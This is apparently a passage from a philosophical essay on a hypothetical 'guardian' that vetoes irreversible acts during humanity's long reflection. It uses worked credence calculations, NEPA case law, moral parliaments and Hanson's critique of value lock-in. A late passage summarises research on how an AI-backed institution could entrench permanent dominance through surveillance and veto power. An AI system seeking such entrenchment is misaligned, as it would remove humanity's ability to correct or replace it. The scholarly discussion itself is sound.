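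### Holding some credence in reserve

To protect particular futures, the guardian also has to assume something about what the unknown theories will favour. It might reserve a credence of 0.1 for them and spread it evenly over three kinds of future: space settlement, wild nature and digital minds. Suppose that losing the whole of its favoured kind would cost each unknown theory 5 points. The reserve then adds this much to the cost of closing any one kind:

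0.1 ÷ 3 × 5 ≈ 0.17

X now receives a penalty of 0.17 even if nobody has thought of T2, and the single-destination treaty Y still receives none, because a1 survives. But 0.17 is only about a ninth of the penalty X would receive if people knew T2 and gave it a credence of 0.30. The reserve would therefore stop X only if the guardian was very cautious or the energy had little value. To raise the penalty to 1.50, the guardian would have to reserve a credence of 0.9, leaving only 0.1 for the theories people can describe.

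The result also depends on how the guardian divides futures into kinds. The table shows the charge from the same reserve of 0.1 under five divisions.

| Kinds of future | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space settlement; wild nature; digital minds | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Biological; digital | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other stars settled; other stars left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space settlement; digital minds; ten forms of wild nature | 0.42 | 0 | 0.04 |
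| Each of the six futures separately | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Spreading the reserve "evenly over kinds" therefore depends on the same choice as the attribute weights. The first division looks fair to us largely because we know all three theories. People who had never thought of T2 might well use the second, in which wild nature is not a separate kind and X counts as no loss.

*Partial Awareness* (2018) makes this dependence explicit in its principle of neutrality towards unawareness. Someone may know that quantum computers differ from ordinary ones but have no idea how. If she follows the principle, she values the two equally, because she is not aware of any property that distinguishes them. Her neutrality therefore depends on the distinctions she can already draw. She could instead value the quantum computer more because she suspects it has some good property she can't define. A guardian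 could protect wild nature on a similar hunch, but it would be relying on a value judgement it could not explain.

### Preferences that adapt to what is left

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls such preferences *adaptive* because they adjust to what is available without the person choosing to adjust them. After X, people might similarly come to think of wild nature as dirty, dangerous and no great loss.

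Adapting can be good for people. Someone who can no longer play the violin is better off if she learns to love singing. But her contentment is not evidence that losing the violin never mattered.

Elster suggests distinguishing adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when the option comes back. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country and prefers the town will probably not change her mind just because a cottage becomes available. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch. The test is sensible, but nobody can carry it out after an irreversible loss. The guardian could avoid relying on adapted preferences by always judging losses by the credences people had beforehand, but it would then ignore whatever later generations had learned.

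### New participants in the reflection

Some acts change who takes part in the reflection. MacAskill argues in a 2025 essay for Forethought that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone has designed. A dictator might not need to watch or threaten a population designed to support him. People may also learn to modify themselves precisely. MacAskill imagines someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher and also chooses to keep wanting to obey, which protects the preference from later revision.

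Suppose everyone has an equal say in the reflection, and humanity is represented by 100 people, of whom 55 hold T1, 30 hold T2 and 15 hold T3. The guardian blocks Z, the permanent ban on digital minds, and someone then creates 100 digital minds that all hold T3. T3's share rises from 15% to 57.5%. If the guardian uses these shares as credences, the expected loss from Z rises from 1.05 to about 4.03, while the expected loss from X falls from 1.50 to 0.75. If the guardian had allowed Z instead, no digital minds would ever have existed to argue for T3. Either decision would look better afterwards because it would affect who was there to judge it.

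The guardian could ban people from creating digital minds during the reflection, but not permanently. This would keep c open, but the reflection would lack the participants who might know most about digital experience. The guardian could instead let digital minds exist but not count their views, which would be hard to justify to anyone who holds T3.

Keeping the same participants would not be neutral either. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older generations die and newer ones have better ideas. Moral progress may also need new people raised without too much pressure to share the prevailing views. If the people who began the reflection lived for ever and admitted nobody else, their early mistakes might never be corrected.

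### Whether later people will choose well

The calculations so far also assume that later people will choose the best future they can identify. Good's theorem needs the same assumption. Skyrms shows how this assumption could fail with the example of a "compulsive loser", who learns correctly from the experiment and then picks the worst act.

The first section introduced the objection that bad futures may be in the hands of indifferent or malicious agents. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list three ways in which later agents might decide better than people today:

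- better values;
- a better understanding of what settling space would be like;
- a greater willingness and ability to act on moral reasons.

The last includes enough coordination to stop a single group from settling space on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think later agents would have to pass a possibly high threshold in all these respects to hold back from space for moral reasons, so slight progress would not be enough.

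*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, divides future civilisations by whether they are able and motivated to change course. Only those that are both can use the option. But a civilisation that is powerful, well coordinated and altruistic is probably not heading for disaster, so it has the least need to change course. Lukas Gloor, quoted at length in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, similarly expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, with compassionate people no longer in control.

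Brauner and Grosse-Holz also estimated the value of having the option not to settle space. When their 90% range for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. For comparison, if the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero and people always chose correctly, the option would be worth about 0.22.

We can include this doubt in the six-futures example by multiplying each loss by the chance that people would actually use the option. Suppose there is only a 40% chance that people will resist settling other stars if T2 turns out to be right. The loss from X is then 0.4 × 1.50 = 0.60. If there is an 80% chance that people would choose a digital civilisation on learning that T3 is right, the loss from Z is 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84, and Z is now the worse proposal. The ranking therefore depends on political forecasts as well as on moral theories.

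Extra options can do harm. Suppose a permanent tyranny scores 0 on every theory, and a later ruler has a one-in-ten chance of imposing it on a civilisation that would otherwise be worth 7.45. Removing that option would raise the expected value by 0.745. So Kreps's first condition, that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, no longer holds when someone may choose badly. One commenter on the post imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips first holding a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue.

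Another commenter replies that the title is too broad, since the argument is about preventing extinction, not about every attempt to preserve options. This is fair, and it favours the guardian. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, warns that settling space too early could leave civilisations too far apart to coordinate. A guardian that blocked early settlement would be trying to prevent one of the points of no return that worry Gloor.

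Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even a civilisation that had reflected carefully would still have some risks to reduce, and it might discover considerations that people today have missed.

The division into able and unable, motivated and unmotivated, also leaves out the cases in between. A fairly decent society might be about to settle space for profit when enough of its citizens become convinced of T2 to stop it. Its future would not already have been good by T2's standards, so keeping b open would make a difference. How much weight the guardian should give such cases depends on how likely they are, and neither Good's theorem nor the model of value refinement gives that probability.

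## Letting a procedure set the weights

People who can't agree on a moral theory, or on how well later generations will choose, may still agree on how to decide. Two neighbours in a boundary dispute rarely agree on where the fence should go, but they usually accept that a court can settle it. Similarly, supporters of T2 and T3 might both accept weights for wild nature and digital minds set by a fair procedure, even if neither side would have chosen those weights.

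### How the guardian would work

The guardian would apply weights that someone else had chosen, perhaps an elected assembly. A case would go through five steps:

1. Someone submits a proposal, such as Z, the permanent ban on digital minds, and may not act on it until the guardian has ruled.
2. The guardian lists the options the proposal would close. For Z, the list has one entry, c.
3. It applies the assembly's weights. With the credences used so far, the expected loss from Z is 1.05.
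4. It compares this loss with a threshold, also chosen by the assembly, and blocks or allows the proposal. If the threshold is 1, it blocks Z.
5. Some years later, it reviews the decision in the light of what people have learned.

In the second step, the assembly would still have to decide how finely to divide futures. The fifth step can lift a block but can't undo an irreversible act.

The guardian can only veto, but whoever sets the weights decides how often it can do so. The table still uses a threshold of 1 and a one-in-ten chance that each destination is uninhabitable, so Y has a small downside.

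| Weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.50, block | 0.22, allow | 1.05, block |
| All halved | 0.75, allow | 0.11, allow | 0.53, allow |
| All multiplied by five | 7.50, block | 1.10, block | 5.25, block |

An assembly that wanted a weak guardian could therefore leave its legal powers alone and simply lower the weights.

### Disclosure without a veto

American environmental law has required something like the second step for more than half a century. The U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025 text), known as NEPA, requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover foreseeable effects, feasible alternatives and "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". Sunstein notes that courts have required agencies to prepare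 it before making such commitments.

NEPA does not forbid the commitments, however. An agency may decide that other values outweigh the environmental damage. Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the law is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The agency had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it covered too little of the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the agency could leave out the effects of separate projects and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to include.

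A guardian with only this power would announce that X closes b and then let X go ahead. The announcement could prevent losses nobody had noticed, but not losses the people in charge were willing to accept. NEPA states broad aims, including an environment that supports "diversity and variety of individual choice", and requires agencies to find ways of considering values that nobody has yet quantified, but it leaves the weighing to the agencies.

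The current text also shows that the outcome depends heavily on who writes the list of losses. Until 2023, the clause covered irreversible commitments of "resources". Congress then amended it to say "Federal resources", so the permanent loss of a privately owned forest now seems to fall outside that clause, though the agency must still report the foreseeable environmental effects of its own action. An assembly could shorten the guardian's list in the same way without changing the weights.

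The scope of each case also matters. Suppose X would destroy no wild areas itself but would make it cheap for others to do so. If the guardian ignored later projects, as the railway agency could, it might allow X and then a long series of small developments without considering the loss of b in any of those cases. If it counted everything X might lead to, it could block most new technology.

Developers can also divide a project themselves. *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026), an article from the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a plan to redesign a public golf course in Washington. The government had split the work into two projects that each fitted an exemption from review. In October 2026 a federal judge found that this probably broke the law and halted the work, including the removal of certain trees. The judge could do this despite the railway ruling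 because choosing an exemption is a legal decision, to which courts probably don't owe the same deference. Supporters of X could similarly propose ten schemes that each took a tenth of the wild areas, so the guardian would need to add up the effects of related proposals.

The procedure would also need a rule for whether continuing an existing practice counts as a proposal. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) mentions a case argued in October 2026 about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires environmental review. If continuing an activity never counts as a proposal, the guardian can do nothing about options that people are already closing.

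### Acting before the case is decided

Like the guardian, a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction has to act before she knows who is right. American courts usually consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether they will suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, how the hardships on each side compare, and what the public interest requires. Irreparable harm is therefore not enough by itself, and since the 1987 ruling mentioned earlier, judges may not presume it just because a case involves the environment.

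We can put the core of this weighing into a formula. Let p be the probability that the challenger is right. A judge who wanted to minimise the expected harm from a mistake would grant the injunction when:

p × harm from wrongly refusing > (1 − p) × harm from wrongly granting

Suppose the challenger has a 40% chance of being right, losing some ancient trees would be a harm of 10, and each year of delay would be a harm of 3 if the challenger is wrong. A one-year halt would then prevent an expected harm of 4 and cause an expected harm of 1.8, so the judge should stop the work. But if the trial would take more than about two years and three months, the expected harm from the delay would be greater. The guardian's "trial" is the long reflection, which might take centuries, so even a modest yearly harm could outweigh a grave permanent loss.

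The judge also has a statute that defines what the trial is about, and past cases that help her estimate p. The guardian would have to rely on the assembly for both the harms and the probabilities.

The lawsuit over President Trump's White House ballroom shows two more ways a procedure can fail to protect an option. A preservation group sued because Congress had not approved the project, which included demolishing the East Wing. As the Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump’s $400 million ballroom* (2026), lower courts ordered work to stop, but the Supreme Court allowed it to continue during the case. The majority found that the group probably had no right to sue and also cited the government's national security concerns, but it did not decide whether the project was legal.

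The guardian would need to decide who could bring a case about Z, since the digital minds with the most at stake do not exist yet. It would also need to halt work on a proposal while reviewing it, so that the work isn't finished before the review is. For example, challengers to the ballroom project accused the White House of trying to "outrun the courts", and key parts of the ballroom could be complete within months, well before most lawsuits end.

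### The moral parliament

None of these legal procedures supplies weights. To get them, the assembly could borrow from the *moral parliament*, which Bostrom (2009) sketched as a rough metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed it into a method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

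In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, and its delegates, who form the largest party, favour the pie. The delegates for her other theories all object to pork, and those for one theory also object strongly to harming clams. The linguine is permissible on theories with a combined credence of 50%. But Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

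How much influence a minority has depends on the voting rule. Newberry and Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A majority then can't ignore a minority, and everyone has a reason to look for a compromise.

In the six-futures example, a parliament of 100 would have 55 delegates for T1, 30 for T2 and 15 for T3. Suppose everyone except T2's delegates would like the energy from X, and everyone except T3's delegates would mildly prefer the ban, Z. Both proposals pass easily under majority voting, but under proportional chances voting X has a 30% chance of being blocked and Z a 15% chance. If T2's and T3's delegates agree to vote against both proposals, each chance rises to 45%. T1's delegates might then prefer a smaller energy scheme that leaves enough wild land to keep b open, and everyone could vote for that.

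A real lottery could still pick an option that hardly anyone wanted. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. They admit that real politicians would realize that no lottery would take place. An assembly of real people would therefore have to hold the lottery or lose much of the incentive to compromise.

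The lottery is especially dangerous when a loss is permanent. Suppose bargaining has raised the chance of blocking Z to 90%, but Z's supporters can propose it again every ten years. The chance that Z fails twenty times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the ban will probably take effect within two centuries. It would be safer for the assembly to vote on weights that cover many proposals than to hold a new lottery each time.

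### Whether the procedure is neutral

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as "value-neutral", but people with different values would want different versions of it. They would first disagree about how to allocate seats. One person can use her own credences, but an assembly for humanity would need a rule for whose credences count. A theory nobody has thought of would also have no delegates.

The order of votes can matter too. Suppose each theory has a third of the seats, and T3 scores b at 3 and the space futures at 2, instead of the other way round. The delegates have to choose one kind of future to protect, and they vote on two at a time:

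- Wild nature beats space settlement, with the votes of T2 and T3.
- Digital minds beat wild nature, with the votes of T1 and T3.
- Space settlement beats digital minds, with the votes of T1 and T2.

The kind of future left out of the first vote wins the second. If the chair begins with space settlement against wild nature, wild nature wins that vote and then loses to digital minds. So the chair can choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major defect. Deciding everything in one enormous bargain would remove the cycles, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to. Newberry and Ord also concede that fully specifying the parliament might be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal governance.

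Procedures still have an advantage over formulas. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* distinguishes people's own uncertainty about morality from the fact that others will inevitably reach different conclusions. Credences help with the uncertainty, but someone who is certain of T2 has no use for a formula that gives T3 a credence of 0.15. She may still accept an assembly in which her side has 30 seats, because she has to live with everyone else and the alternative might be a conflict she would lose. The guardian could then justify the weights to her without claiming that they are correct.

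But this consent is weakest for irreversible acts. People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they might win the next one, but no later election can bring back b after X. The assembly could protect minorities without requiring unanimity by letting any group with enough seats block an act. If the minimum is 25 seats, T2's supporters can stop X, but T3's can't stop Z. If it is 15, T3's supporters can stop Z too, so the choice of minimum decides whether c survives.

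A fair procedure also leaves the causal circle in place, because people who grow up without wild nature may elect few delegates who care about it.

### The lock-in paradox and Hanson's objections

Whatever procedure people choose, they would have to make it hard to change. Otherwise, the first majority that wanted to launch ships could abolish the guardian and launch them. MacAskill calls this the *lock-in paradox*: humanity needs to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In passages Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that a completely hands-off approach would leave the future to whichever ideologies built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their rivals. He suggests, for example, that international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating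 a market.

Hanson replies that this could bring about what MacAskill fears. He says values might stop changing either because a single power takes over and enforces its own, or because competition gradually selects the values that spread best. MacAskill's rules are meant to slow that selection, but they need a central power strong enough to restrain whole nations, which makes a takeover more likely. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He suspects that many people who favour such regulation really want to protect their present values, though he credits MacAskill with being less sure that those values are best.

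He also doubts the benefits. He thinks expert deliberation has not been a large force in past changes of values, so he does not expect it to become one. If he is right, a guardian could protect centuries of debate that changed very little, while the losses from its vetoes kept growing.

A veto over the right things can be enough to rule, even though a body that can only say no seems less dangerous than other central powers. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest that to stay dominant for millions of years, an institution with advanced AI might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space. A guardian of the long reflection would probably want to block all three, which would make it hard to remove even though it could not tell people how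 to live.

Hanson's own scepticism provides some reassurance. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last a very long time while their values change greatly, so he doubts that lasting power is enough for permanent lock-in. But this also means a guardian might drift from its mandate during a long reflection. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to prevent drift, such as having many AI systems judge a question separately and following the majority. Too much caution, though, could end the reflection the guardian was supposed to protect. Finnveden and colleagues note that an extremely cautious institution might even prevent any reasoning that could change its values and halt progress in philosophy.

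### What blocking closes

Blocking a proposal can close options through delay. The agency approved the Utah railway in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Congress has tried to limit such delays. NEPA now generally gives agencies two years to finish a full statement and caps its length at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. Developers can ask a court to enforce the deadlines. When an agency considers doing nothing as an alternative, it must also analyse any environmental damage that would result.

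The guardian could adopt a broader version of this last rule and list the options that each veto puts at risk. Suppose humanity needs the energy from X to reach other stars, and in each century without it there is a 2% chance of permanently losing the ability to go. Losing it would lower the best score on T1 from 10 to 6, which is an expected loss of 0.55 × 4 = 2.2. The expected loss from blocking therefore reaches:

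2.2 × (1 − 0.98^n) after n centuries

This passes 1.50, the loss from allowing X, after about 57 centuries, so blocking X makes sense only if the reflection is shorter than that. If the chance is 10% per century, blocking X stops making sense after 11 centuries. The guardian therefore needs an estimate of how long the reflection will take, as well as the weights, to decide what to do.

### Limits on the guardian

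The assembly could publish the weights, the threshold and the rules for describing futures before any case arrives. This would make it harder for the guardian to adjust them to get the verdict it wanted, and anyone could check its arithmetic. But it would also help developers design proposals that stayed just below the threshold, which is another reason to count related proposals together.

If every veto lapsed after fifty years unless the assembly renewed it, Z could go ahead the first time its opponents lost a renewal vote. It would be safer for the *weights* to expire. The assembly would have to vote on new weights every fifty years, and the guardian would then rehear its old cases. Each veto would stay in force until the new ruling. The guardian's mandate could expire too, which would partly answer Hanson, but the assembly would need another way to stop irreversible acts in the meantime.

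An appeal court could review the guardian's decisions to allow irreversible acts more strictly than its decisions to block things. People can ask again later if the guardian blocks something, so the court might only check that the decision was reasonable and well explained, as American courts do with agencies. When the guardian allows an irreversible act, the court could examine the case afresh and suspend the act until it had finished. Each moral theory with more than a small credence could have a representative entitled to appeal, so that someone could contest Z before any digital minds existed.

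The most effective limit on the guardian's power would probably be a short list of protected options. It might cover the last large wild areas, the possibility of creating digital minds, and access to other star systems. The guardian would consider X and Z but have no say over Y, which leaves one route to the stars open, or over the demolition of a theatre. Whoever wrote the list would still be making value judgements, and the list would omit any future nobody had thought of. If entries are easy to add, the guardian can protect newly discovered values, but any large enough group can also use the guardian against projects they dislike. If entries are hard to add, the guardian stays weak, and people may lose an option before they can agree to protect it.
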